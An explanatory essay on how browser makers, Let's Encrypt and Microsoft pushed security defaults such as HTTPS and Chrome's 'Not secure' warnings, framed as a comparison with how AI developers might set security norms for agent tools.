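# How platform vendors forced security defaults: HTTPS, Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing, and the comparison with AI agent tools

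## What HTTPS, defaults and platform vendors are

A platform vendor is a company that makes a product other people's software or websites depend on to run or to reach their users. Microsoft is one, because most programs for personal computers run on Windows. Google is another, because a large share of web pages are read in its browser, Chrome. By changing its product, a platform vendor can change how programs or websites it doesn't own behave. Twice in recent decades, platform vendors used this position to push other people's software and websites towards better security.

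One case is the web's move from HTTP to HTTPS. HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol, is the set of rules by which a browser requests a page and a server sends it. HTTPS adds encryption and proof of the server's identity. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that gives websites the certificates HTTPS requires, opened to the public in December 2015, as its founders, Aas, Barnes and colleagues, recount in *Let's Encrypt*. Chrome began to label some HTTP pages "Not Secure" in January 2017 and all of them in July 2018, according to *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. In October 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, by DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission before it makes an HTTP connection, unless they switch the feature off.

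The other case began in January 2002, when Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent the company's staff a memo that put security ahead of new features. In 2004 Microsoft adopted the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which required security work at each stage of building a product. That August it released Windows XP Service Pack 2, an update that turned on the firewall by default.

AI agents are language models that take actions through software tools, often over many steps. Both cases bear on the claim that an AI developer with a strong interest in safety can set security norms for the whole industry by building what agents run on. This includes the client program that controls what an agent may do without approval, and shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024. Whether the claim holds depends on what gave the browser makers and Microsoft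 their leverage, and on whether an AI developer has anything similar.

### One page request over HTTP

Suppose a woman in a café joins the open Wi-Fi and visits a medical advice website that uses plain HTTP. Her laptop sends the request by radio to the café's access point, which passes it to the café's internet service provider, which forwards it through other networks to the website's server. The page comes back the same way. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) notes that the original 1991 design of HTTP did nothing about security. The request and the reply therefore travel as readable text at every step. If she has an account on the site, the request also carries a login cookie, a token the server uses to recognise her.

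Anyone within radio range can intercept all this. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, dates the change in site owners' attitudes to 2010, when Eric Butler released Firesheep, an easy-to-use program that intercepted unencrypted HTTP traffic and let its user take over other people's accounts. Reading an unencrypted page can also reveal private information, even when there is no account to steal. Basques, in *Why HTTPS matters*, gives the example of employees who disclose a health condition to their employer just by reading unprotected medical articles.

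Whoever relays the traffic can also change it. Comcast, an American internet provider, has inserted notices about data limits into web pages its customers were viewing, according to APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. The access point may also not belong to the café. *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, by Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues, lists a rogue hotspot among the ways to manipulate traffic. The person running it could send the woman a page with altered medical advice or attached malware, and neither she nor the website's owner would see anything wrong.

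### The same request over HTTPS

If the site uses HTTPS, the server sends a certificate before the laptop requests any page. The certificate is a signed statement that a public cryptographic key belongs to a given domain name. During the opening exchange, the server must also prove that it holds the matching private key.

An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the site's operator controls the domain. Mirian and colleagues describe a simple check in which the operator has to serve a file chosen by the CA, which only somebody in control of the site could do.

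The browser checks the CA against its root store, the list of certificate authorities it trusts. Operating systems have root stores too. At Google, members of the Chrome Security Team run the programme that decides which CAs are on Chrome's list. A listed CA often signs the certificate of an intermediate CA, which signs the website's, so the browser follows the signatures up to a CA on the list. It also checks that the certificate covers the domain the woman typed and has not expired. If these checks succeed, the browser and server agree on fresh keys and encrypt the rest of the conversation. Otherwise, the browser shows an interstitial, a full-page warning that the user must get past before the site loads.

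The eavesdropper at the next table now picks up scrambled data. The internet provider can still tell which site the woman is visiting, but not which page she reads. The rogue hotspot can divert her to its own server, but that server doesn't have the private key for the site's real certificate, and no trusted CA should issue a new certificate to someone who doesn't control the domain.

Any CA can sign a certificate for any domain name, so a breach at one CA exposes the entire system, as Asghari and colleagues stress. Whoever edits a root store has real power over CAs, because a CA that the main browsers do not trust has very little to sell.

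HTTPS has limits even when every CA does its job. A certificate shows that the server belongs to the domain, but a scammer can get a valid one for his own domain. Aas and colleagues list phishing, the use of fake sites to collect passwords, among the problems that Let's Encrypt has not solved. HTTPS also protects only the connections that use it. When Ozment and Schechter (2006) wrote *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, browsers tried HTTP first unless the address began with "https". Most secure sites answered that first request over HTTP with an instruction to switch, which an attacker could intercept. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that many such redirects still occur, too briefly for Chrome to display a label, and points out that an attacker needs only one insecure navigation.

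### Why insecurity persists without outside pressure

A default is the setting that applies when the user or developer doesn't choose one. For most of the web's history, browsers and servers both defaulted to unencrypted HTTP. Both had supported encryption for years, but 55 to 70% of browser page loads still used HTTP in 2015, according to figures that Aas and colleagues cite.

Part of the explanation is that the site's owner has to do the work of switching to HTTPS, while the harm from not switching falls mainly on visitors. The owner of the medical site has to learn that HTTPS exists, decide it is worth having, get a certificate (which in 2015 usually cost money), configure the server, and renew the certificate before it expires. The owner must also make sure that no image or script on the page still loads over HTTP, because browsers may block such "mixed content" and the page may then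 stop working. Advertising can give a site another reason not to switch. Asghari and colleagues argue that a site which earns money from content embedded from other companies has a strong incentive not to deploy HTTPS. For visitors, one risk is malware. Own Your Online's *Network security*, a New Zealand government guide for businesses, warns that attackers can plant it in an unprotected page and that the business's customers may then download it.

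Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that this mismatch makes systems in general less secure, since they are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the one who suffers. In their banking example, American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks mostly got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to bank staff growing careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

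Visitors could in principle punish careless sites by leaving, but only if they noticed the carelessness. Anderson and Moore compare software to the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will not pay extra for good ones. Browsers once made this worse. The Chrome team pointed out in its original proposal that browsers warned about faulty HTTPS but never about HTTP, which offers no security. A site owner who forgot to renew a certificate therefore drew warnings that an owner who had never installed one did not. Aas and colleagues report that before Let's Encrypt, about a fifth of trusted certificates lapsed at renewal time.

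Few users try to protect themselves through their settings. Asghari and colleagues judged that only a very small, technically skilled group would ever use browser preferences to block a certificate authority (CA), though they drew this from earlier literature and did not measure it, and blocking a CA is an obscure task. Chrome's history also suggests this. From 2022 it offered an opt-in setting that warned before any HTTP site, but the share of traffic over HTTPS stayed roughly at the level it had reached around 2020. *Optional Security Is Not An Option* (Trammell, 2018), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, adds a reason why even willing users give up. If misconfigured servers set off far more alarms than attackers do, the alarms cause the user more trouble than the rare attack would, and it becomes sensible to switch the protection off.

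There is also a problem of who goes first. Ozment and Schechter set it out as a simple model. Let A be the group that has already adopted a security technology, b(A) the benefit one more user would get by joining, and c the cost of joining. The benefit never falls as A grows, and the user joins once

b(A) > c.

If b(A) is below c for everyone while A is small, nobody starts, even where all of them would gain by moving together.

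Technologies that prove identity, as HTTPS does, face a harder version. When a page arrives without proof of origin, the browser cannot tell whether it is a forgery or simply comes from an honest site that never adopted HTTPS. Accepting such pages throws away most of the protection. Refusing them cuts the user off from every site that has not moved. Refusal therefore pays only when

b(A) > c + d(A),

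where d(A) is the cost of losing all the sites outside A. In 2015, when by Thompson and colleagues' figures only 30 to 45% of navigations in Chrome used HTTPS, a browser that refused HTTP would have blocked more than half of what its users wanted to see. No browser maker could do that alone and keep its users. And as long as browsers accepted HTTP without complaint, a site owner had little to gain from leaving it.

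The deadlock was never complete. Trammell notes that each site that adopted HTTPS benefited immediately, unlike with some other internet security protocols, and credits the faster adoption after 2013 to a coordinated effort that followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. Outside pressure had also worked earlier on a smaller scale, when Visa and Mastercard got online merchants to use HTTPS by requiring it. But the card companies could not require it of other sites, and in 2006 Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 server certificates, compared with 40 million registered names under .com alone.

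### What a platform vendor can do about it

A browser maker reaches far more of the web than a card company does, and it has more than one way to press. Across the two cases platform vendors used six means:

- They lowered the cost of the secure choice. Staff of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, helped to found Let's Encrypt, whose certificates are free.
- They warned users about the insecure choice, as Chrome does with HTTP pages.
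- They withheld features. A page that wants to take pictures, record sound or work offline must use HTTPS, as Basques explains.
- They withdrew trust. Chromium's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive* includes a rule under which Chrome may remove a CA that breaks the programme's requirements, or limit which of its certificates the browser accepts.
- They changed the defaults of their own products, as Microsoft did with the Windows firewall.
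- They changed how they build software, so that fewer flaws reach users in the first place. This is the purpose of the SDL.

Free certificates reduce c in the model above. Warnings and withheld features address the mismatch between cost and harm, because the site owner is now harmed too when visitors see "Not Secure" or the site cannot use the camera.

The means also differ in how much breakage they cause, that is, how many sites or programs stop working because a platform changed its rules. In its original proposal, the Chrome team promised that HTTP sites would continue to work and that only the browser's indicator would change. Withdrawing trust causes much more breakage. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives websites until 15 March 2027 to replace any certificate that depends on an ECDSA P-256 CA key. After that date, visitors to sites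 that still use such a certificate will see a full-page interstitial. How much breakage a vendor can accept depends on how many sites have already moved. DeBlasio and colleagues write that while HTTP traffic was still significant, a label was the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling the user's experience.

A vendor with these means may still lack a reason to use them. Anderson and Moore argue that a company still building its market position commonly ignores security, because it needs outside developers and strict rules make their work harder. Once it has won the market, it can be stricter, but they warn that it then tends to add more security than users need, to lock its customers in.

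## How Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic

In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate for one domain name. According to Aas and colleagues, prices ranged from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec, although browsers treated the products identically. A wildcard certificate, which covers all the subdomains of a domain, averaged $766. Symantec charged an extra $597 a year for a certificate that used a more modern type of key. Certificate authorities also bundled certificates with vulnerability scans and warranties, which made it hard for buyers to tell what they were paying for.

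One CA, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged to revoke them (cancel them before they expired). That became a problem in 2014, when a software flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to revoke their certificates.

Getting and installing a certificate also took work. The owner of a small site had to generate a key, prepare a signing request, prove control of the domain and wait for the CA, sometimes for days. The owner then had to configure the server, often by copying commands from a tutorial without understanding them. Usability studies that Aas and colleagues cite found that installation often took administrators over an hour, even if the CA issued the certificate immediately. Owners had to repeat the process every year or so. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and that about 13%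 were configured so badly that some visitors' software could not reach the site.

If a certificate authority had only made certificates free, much of the cost of joining (c in Ozment and Schechter's model) would have remained.

### Two projects that merged

In 2012 Peter Eckersley of the EFF and Alex Halderman, a University of Michigan professor, were leading work on a protocol to issue and renew certificates automatically. At the same time, a Mozilla team led by Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla was planning a free, automated certificate authority. The two groups joined forces in May 2013 and that month founded a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run the authority. They announced Let's Encrypt in November 2014 and issued its first publicly trusted certificate in September 2015.

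### How a server gets a certificate

The protocol is called ACME, short for Automated Certificate Management Environment. The site's owner installs an ACME client, a program that deals with the CA on the server's behalf. The EFF wrote one of the first, now called Certbot. If the owner of a medical advice site runs Certbot, the exchange goes like this:

1. The client creates a pair of keys for its account and registers the public one with the CA. It signs its later requests with the private one, so the owner needs no password.
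2. The client sends an order, which lists the domain names the certificate should cover.
3. The CA generates a random token for each name and sends it back with a list of challenges, the tests it will accept as proof of control.
4. The client completes one of them. For the HTTP challenge, it puts a file containing the token at a fixed address on the website. For the DNS challenge, it puts a value in the domain's records in the DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses.
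5. The client reports that it has finished, and the CA fetches the file or the record to check it.
6. The client sends a signing request with the public key that the website will use. The CA signs the certificate and returns it.
7. Certbot installs the certificate and edits the server's configuration. If its automated checks then fail, it undoes the changes.

ACME has no separate procedure for renewal, so the client orders a new certificate before the old one expires. According to EFF, recent versions of Certbot renew a certificate when a third of its lifetime is left, or half if it lasts less than ten days.

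In the 90 days to 22 September 2019, clients completed 266 million challenges, 86% by HTTP and 13% by DNS. Let's Encrypt requires the DNS challenge for wildcard certificates because anyone who can edit a domain's DNS records can already create any subdomain. ACME also automates revocation. Anyone who proves possession of a certificate's private key can have the certificate revoked, including a stranger who finds a leaked key.

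No employee of Let's Encrypt approves certificates, and the software has no manual override. This rules out staff mistakes, a common cause of wrongly issued certificates at other CAs. Correct issuance therefore depends entirely on the design of the challenges, and one early design failed. In 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén showed that many hosting companies let customers upload certificates for domains they did not own. On such a host, one customer could pass Let's Encrypt's TLS-SNI challenge for another customer's site. Let's Encrypt disabled the challenge immediately, allowed it again for a few providers that were not vulnerable, and eventually replaced it.

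A harder problem is that the CA makes its check over the same insecure network that HTTPS is supposed to protect against, so an attacker who can redirect the CA's request to his own server can answer the challenge himself. Let's Encrypt defends against this by sending the request from several places at once, since an attacker is less likely to control all the routes. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) reported plans to go from five requests to seven in November 2026, one from the main data centre and six from elsewhere. The main server and a quorum of the others must receive the right answer. Aas and colleagues concede that measures like this cannot stop every such attack, and that there may be no easy solution.

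### Why free and automatic went together

Aas and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt's success to offering certificates that were both free and automated, a combination no earlier certificate authority had tried. Some had free tiers and others had some automation, but either feature is much less useful without the other.

A CA that gives away millions of certificates cannot afford to pay people to process them. Automation keeps the cost of each certificate close to zero, and ISRG's budget barely changed while issuance grew enormously. Charging for certificates also makes automation harder. Hosting companies that wanted HTTPS on every customer's site would have had to pay for each certificate, which most would have found difficult or impossible. A small site owner can set up a free certificate once and forget about it, without the risk that renewal will stop when a credit card expires.

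The same thinking led Let's Encrypt to issue certificates that expired after 90 days, when CAs in 2015 normally sold ones that lasted a year or more. The short lifetime was meant to limit how long somebody with a stolen private key could impersonate a site, because some browsers and other programs do not check whether a CA has revoked a certificate. It was also meant to push owners to automate, since few people want to renew by hand every quarter. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* adds that manual renewal still had to be possible. Tools were immature in 2015, and the founders cared more about everybody being able to use HTTPS than about everybody automating it.

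The push to automate renewal seems to have worked. Aas and colleagues found that among the million most popular sites, 2.2% of those with Let's Encrypt certificates were serving an expired one, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites. The comparison is not quite fair, because popular sites probably have better administrators. Still, Let's Encrypt's users had the lower rate even though they had to renew about four times as often as holders of one-year certificates.

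Let's Encrypt is now cutting certificate lifetimes again, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days that takes effect in March 2029. *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) announces that the default will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027, and that the last 90-day certificate should expire on 11 May. The default will fall to 45 days in February 2028. Site owners can already choose six-day certificates.

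The shorter lifetimes will cause problems for some people who automated renewal badly. Markovic (2026) warns in *Let's Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* that administrators who hardcoded their renewal dates have to change them. A server that renews every 60 days would have four days to spare with a 64-day certificate. With a 45-day certificate, it would serve an expired one for 15 days out of every 60.

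A newer extension to ACME lets the CA advise clients when to renew, so they don't have to follow a fixed schedule. ISRG had the idea after a mistake in its validation process forced it to revoke about two million certificates in January 2022. A client that supports the extension can replace a certificate before the CA revokes it, so the site stays up.

Automation also makes it easier to change the cryptography. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) set early February 2027 as the target for offering post-quantum certificates. It also recommended that ACME clients request longer keys by default. The EFF is preparing Certbot for the change, and *How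 EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) puts the number of domains involved at nearly 50 million. Site owners who never chose a key size get the client's default, so an update to one program can strengthen a very large number of sites.

### How a new authority became trusted at once

A new certificate authority (CA) can apply to join the root stores, but acceptance only helps visitors whose devices have received the updated list. Android phones could take years to receive it. Until then, many visitors to a site that used the new CA would have seen a full-page browser warning.

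ISRG first looked into buying a root, a CA key that devices already trusted. Aas and colleagues put the price at $1 million to $8 million, depending on factors such as how widely devices trusted the root and how long it had before it expired. For comparison, ISRG spent about $3 million in all of 2018. It made a few offers but never completed a purchase.

In October 2014 IdenTrust, an established certificate authority (CA) that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted, agreed to cross-sign Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificate. Browsers could then follow the signatures from a website's certificate up to IdenTrust's root and accept the chain, without any changes by browser makers or updates by users. IdenTrust also provided data-centre space that met the audit requirements for CAs.

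In ISRG's *10 years* (2025), Aas writes that Let's Encrypt could not have launched without IdenTrust. He adds that the company had no precedent for the arrangement and little reason to pay attention to the proposal. For almost three years, the project depended on this one incumbent's willingness to help a newcomer that gave certificates away. By August 2018, all the major root stores included ISRG's own root.

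A comparison with DANE (DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities), an earlier attempt to give any server free proof of identity, shows why the cross-signature mattered. With DANE, a site's owner publishes the site's key in the DNS, protected by digital signatures, and does not need a conventional CA. The standard was published in 2012, three years before Let's Encrypt opened, but by 2019 no major browser supported it and almost no servers used it. Site owners and browser makers each had reason to wait for the other, the deadlock that Ozment and Schechter describe.

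Let's Encrypt issued the kind of certificate that browsers already accepted, so the first site to install one got the full benefit immediately. DANE needed browsers to change, and it stalled. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that DANE had other faults, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compatibility. But other schemes that needed browser changes also stalled, including Sovereign Keys, which Eckersley proposed in 2011 before helping to found Let's Encrypt.

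### How large it became

By January 2019, a little over three years after it opened, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names and had more valid certificates than all other browser-trusted CAs combined. The Next Web's *Let's Encrypt has now issued a billion free HTTPS certificates* quotes the organisation's figures for June 2017: 46 million websites, 11 full-time staff and an annual budget of $2.61 million. That comes to less than six cents per website. By May 2019 ISRG still had only 13 full-time staff.

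Much of Let's Encrypt's volume came from companies that obtained certificates for many site owners at once. About 200 hosting providers, including Squarespace and WordPress, had built Let's Encrypt into their services, so their customers got HTTPS without doing anything. A single hosting company, Unified Layer, accounted for nearly 34 million sites, or 27% of the publicly reachable names on Let's Encrypt certificates. About half of all domains got their certificates through a plugin for cPanel, a control panel that many hosts give their customers. Half of all client machines ran Certbot, but they requested only about 16% of the certificates. For most small sites, therefore, the host decided to use HTTPS and the owner never ran an ACME client.

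Certificate counts also overstate how much of people's browsing Let's Encrypt protected. None of the 100 most popular websites used it until Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, switched in July 2019. Only 3.6% of the secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version relied on a Let's Encrypt certificate. The large sites mostly had HTTPS already, often with more expensive certificates. Let's Encrypt brought HTTPS to millions of small sites that had none. Chrome's warnings arrived in the same period, so issuance figures cannot show how much of the growth in HTTPS Let's Encrypt caused.

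ISRG (2025) reports that Let's Encrypt went from serving 492 million websites to 762 million in one year. By then it had issued over seven billion certificates, and on some days it issued ten million. Aas attributes the recent growth in issuance essentially to the growth of the whole web, but that is hard to reconcile with a rise of more than 50% in websites served in a year, so some of the new sites probably came from other certificate authorities.

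Let's Encrypt's market share depends on whether one counts websites or certificates issued. In January 2026, W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) had it on 60.7% of all websites, a 64.1% market share among CAs. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) gives it 54.5% of the certificates issued in 2026. That method counts every renewal as a new certificate, which should favour a CA with short-lived certificates, so the lower figure suggests that its competitors now reissue often too. Let's Encrypt is the largest CA on the web by either measure, and *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) also describes it that way.

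### Certificates for phishing sites

The most common complaint about Let's Encrypt is that criminals use it. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019, and many of them had Let's Encrypt certificates. Some critics wanted CAs to refuse such sites or revoke their certificates.

Aas and colleagues reply that a CA is in a bad position to police content. It deals with a site only briefly, when it issues a certificate, and the site's pages can change completely an hour later. It can act only by denying service to the entire domain, which would be absurd for, say, a major news site with malware in one advertisement on one page. Let's Encrypt used to check applicants against Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites, but it stopped. Browsers can check each page as it loads and block only that page, so the founders think browsers should police content instead.

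Paid certificates of the same type were no better in this respect, because the CA checked only that the buyer controlled the domain. CAs also sell certificates for which they examine a company's registration papers, but research found that visitors did not notice or understand the difference. Free certificates did spare scammers a small expense and a payment that investigators might have traced, and the founders' reply does not address this. Part of the damage, though, came from browsers marking HTTPS with a positive symbol, which users could mistake for approval of the site's content.

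### Who paid, and why a nonprofit runs it

The founders chose a nonprofit because the rules for one would help keep the service stable and trustworthy over the long term. A nonprofit has no owners and no profit motive, must be fairly open about its affairs, and has to serve the public. This matters more now that most websites use Let's Encrypt, because a company with that share of the market could start to charge, or its owners could sell it to someone who would. StartCom, for example, issued free certificates but charged a fee to revoke them. Relying so heavily on one organisation is still a risk, even if it is a nonprofit. ISRG lists only 25 staff across all its projects, and as an American body it must refuse service to people and organisations under certain US sanctions.

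Let's Encrypt gives its certificates away, so someone else has to pay for them. Aas names five initial sponsors: Mozilla, the EFF, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust. In 2018 ISRG got 83% of its funding from corporate sponsors. In the first ten months of 2025 sponsorships made up 40% of its income, and most of the rest came from grants and contributions. ISRG has also received public money, including €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency for what ISRG calls post-quantum readiness.

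In 2026, Let's Encrypt lists Google Chrome, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its top-level sponsors, and Mozilla one level below. Hosting companies such as OVH, Squarespace and Wix, which would otherwise have to buy certificates for their customers or run a CA themselves, also contribute. Several of these companies have a say in how ISRG is run, and its 2025 board included people from Mozilla, Cisco, Amazon Web Services and OVHcloud.

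The browser makers' position is less straightforward because Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each maintain a root store, and so must judge a CA that they also help to pay for. Google also runs a large CA, Google Trust Services, which Hurst founded. Yet all three benefit when any site can get a free certificate. In ISRG's 2025 report, Rescorla says the founders wanted certificates to be cheap and easy because then people "don't really have any excuse not to encrypt". Browser makers that planned to put warnings on HTTP sites first needed such certificates to be available.

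## How Chrome came to warn about HTTP pages

On 12 December 2014, a year before Let's Encrypt opened, the Chrome security team published its plan to warn users about HTTP pages. Chris Palmer sent it to four mailing lists for browser makers and web developers and asked for comments (*Proposal*, 2014). At the time, Firefox users loaded 32.3% of pages over HTTPS, according to figures in *HTTPS or bust*, a post by Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites.

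### The 2014 proposal

Browsers put a padlock on HTTPS pages and left HTTP pages unmarked, so a visitor could spot an insecure page only by noticing that the padlock was missing and knowing what that meant. The team argued that people generally don't notice when a sign is missing. Its proposal cited *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, a 2007 study in which even participants whose passwords were at risk failed to react properly when the signs of HTTPS were absent.

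Browsers also warned about faulty HTTPS but not about HTTP. Peter Bowen gave a common example in the mailing-list discussion. If an HTTPS page had a few insecure images, the browser put a yellow warning sign over the padlock, so a site owner who wasn't sure that every image was secure could avoid the warning by staying on HTTP.

The proposal sorted connections into three groups. Valid HTTPS was "secure", valid HTTPS with minor faults was "dubious", and broken HTTPS and plain HTTP were both "non-secure". Browser makers would first mark HTTP pages as dubious and later as non-secure. Eventually they would remove the marks from HTTPS pages, because a secure connection would be what everybody expected. They could move from one stage to the next on fixed dates or when HTTPS became common enough. For the second option the team offered some thresholds to start the discussion:

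- When more than 65% of use was secure, mark HTTP as dubious.
- Above 75%, mark HTTP as non-secure.
- Above 85%, stop marking HTTPS.

Chromium's copy of the proposal does not settle whether the percentages should measure page loads, loads of individual resources such as images, or time spent. These measures could give quite different results, since someone can spend an hour on one secure page and then open twenty insecure ones in five minutes.

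Chrome introduced its warnings gradually, in part because research showed that users become blind to warnings they see too often (Emily Schechter, *Moving Towards a More Secure Web*, 2016). In December 2014, a label on every HTTP page would have appeared on about two pages out of three. Waiting for HTTPS to spread meant that users would see fewer warnings.

### What site owners objected to

Eduardo Robles Elvira, a web developer, was the first to reply to Palmer. He warned that the plan would anger website owners unless certificates became free and easy to get. Palmer agreed, called Let's Encrypt a great help, and promised that the team would monitor HTTPS adoption closely before changing anything.

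Another participant, whose site was a single static page about a company, asked why it needed a certificate. Domenic Denicola answered that without one, other parties could alter the page to say bad things about the company, and visitors wouldn't know. Palmer added that a browser has no way to determine what a page means to its reader, since some single-page sites are about cats and others are about religion, politics or health. Palmer argued that the browser should therefore show how the page was sent and let the reader decide how much that matters.

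Owners of old sites had a more practical complaint. Igor Bukanov gave the example of pages with YouTube videos embedded over HTTP. If the owner switched the pages to HTTPS, browsers would block the videos as mixed content. Fixing the links might mean changing text stored in a database or rewriting the code that inserted the videos, so a hosting company couldn't turn on HTTPS for all its customers without breaking some of their pages. Bukanov wanted a transitional mode in which the server encrypted the page but the browser treated it as ordinary HTTP, with no padlock and nothing blocked.

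Michal Zalewski of Google replied that an active attacker could immediately defeat such a mode if browsers did not distinguish between encrypted and unencrypted HTTP. Bukanov accepted that it would be weak, but he meant it only as a bridge to proper HTTPS. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla suggested that owners leave the page itself on HTTP, load everything in it over HTTPS, and have browsers report whatever still used HTTP, which they could already do. Palmer conceded that there was a collective action problem, since a site could not move until the companies whose content it embedded had moved too. He advised asking those companies to offer HTTPS.

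One participant, who ran a website alone with about 100,000 visitors a month, had moved it to HTTPS two months earlier. Some of his pages had mixed content, a small problem that took 99% of the time he spent on the move. He doubted that the work would be worthwhile, because his visitors did not understand or care about HTTPS. He still fully supported the proposal, because a label would make visitors more aware of the difference between HTTP and HTTPS.

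Another small site owner expected the label to drive visitors away, and compared it to cookie notices, which he said had taught people that all cookies are evil. Adrienne Porter Felt of the Chrome team replied that if visitors were content with an unencrypted site, they would still be content after Chrome told them about it. Her reply assumed that people would read the warning correctly, which the owner doubted. But if the label did drive visitors away, site owners would have a new reason to switch to HTTPS. When the general label arrived in 2018, Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* listed motivating site owners as one of the label's purposes.

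### From password pages to all HTTP pages

The team had hoped to start in 2015, but the first labels appeared in January 2017 with Chrome 56. The browser showed "Not secure" in the address bar if an HTTP page contained a password field, or if the user interacted with a credit card field. Schechter said the team chose these pages because the data was particularly sensitive. By then, desktop Chrome users were loading more than half of their pages over HTTPS.

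Three months later, Schechter reported in *Next steps toward more connection security* (2017) that the fraction of desktop navigations leading to HTTP pages with password or credit card forms had fallen by 23% since the change.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because HTTPS was spreading across the web. In Cloudflare's Firefox figures, which allow a rough comparison, the share of all page loads that used HTTP fell from 48.1% to 43.7% between the end of January and late April, a relative drop of about 9%. The pages that Chrome labelled therefore seem to have improved more than twice as fast as the web in general, although the two figures come from different browsers. Chrome's label may not account for all of the difference, because Mozilla announced in January 2017 that Firefox would show its own warning when a user clicked into a password field on an HTTP page. The 23% also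 counts visits, not sites, so a few large sites that secured their login pages could account for much of it. But it may also understate the label's effect, because Google had announced the label in September 2016 and the figure leaves out site owners who acted before January.

In October 2017, Chrome 62 extended the label to any HTTP page once the user typed anything into it, even a search term, since other people on the network could read that too. It also labeled every HTTP page opened in Incognito, Chrome's private browsing mode, where Schechter thought users probably expected more privacy. Phones had no room for the words, so Chrome showed only an icon there.

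In July 2018, Chrome 68 began labeling all HTTP pages "Not secure". Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018) had announced the change in February, when HTTPS protected over 68% of Chrome traffic on Windows and Android. Cloudflare forecast that 74.8% of page loads would be secure by the release date, close to the 75% that the 2014 proposal had suggested for this stage. Chrome had introduced its first labels before reaching the proposal's earlier threshold of 65%, but only on a small part of the web.

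The label applied to companies' internal sites as well as public ones. Trend Micro's *Chrome Will Mark Unencrypted HTTP Sites as “Not Secure” in July* reported concerns about whether all enterprises could make the necessary changes.

Chrome 70, released in October 2018, turned the label red when a user entered data on an HTTP page. Schechter explained in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (2018) that HTTP had previously been too common for a strong red warning. The team also intended to give every HTTP page the same red mark as a page with broken HTTPS, but set no date.

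### Removing the padlock

Chrome began removing its marks from HTTPS pages in September 2018, when version 69 dropped the word "Secure" and the "https://" at the start of the address. Schechter argued that users should be able to assume a page is safe and see a mark only when it isn't.

Christian Heutger had argued for nearly the opposite in the 2014 discussion. Since scammers can get ordinary certificates, he feared that people would now be "phished" and "scammed" over encrypted connections. He wanted browsers to save the green padlock for extended validation certificates, for which a CA also examines the organisation behind the site. Palmer replied that without HTTPS a visitor has to trust the site's operator and the operators of every network in between. With an ordinary certificate, the visitor has to trust only the site's operator, which Palmer called a huge win. He also thought that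 only certificates as easy to deploy as ordinary ones could protect the web at scale, and noted that many people in the discussion found even those too difficult.

Chrome later made extended validation less prominent. In August 2019, *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019) announced that Chrome 77 would move the badge for these certificates out of the address bar, so users would have to click the padlock to see it.

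Cloudflare expected the padlock to disappear in January 2019, but Google did not announce the change until May 2023, in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). Google planned it for Chrome 117 that September. The replacement was a "tune" icon, which usually leads to settings. TechSpot reported Google's view that the new icon was neutral and did not imply that a site was trustworthy.

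Google's own researchers had found a good reason to drop the padlock. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 people for *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), and 89% had misconceptions about what the padlock meant. When the researchers asked people to judge whether a site was trustworthy, only 23% to 44% mentioned it. An earlier eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen found that most participants did look at the lock icon during common online tasks. People may therefore see the symbol without understanding it or relying on it.

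### Why Google moved from labels to permission

DeBlasio and colleagues identify three weaknesses in a "Not secure" label. Users can overlook it, redirects are too brief to show it, and, most seriously, it appears only after the browser has made the connection. If the woman in the café connects through a rogue hotspot, her laptop sends its request and receives the attacker's page before she can read the label.

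Google had been saying something similar since at least August 2023, when 9to5Google (2023) quoted its view that the label was "insufficient". At that time, 5 to 10% of Chrome traffic still used HTTP.

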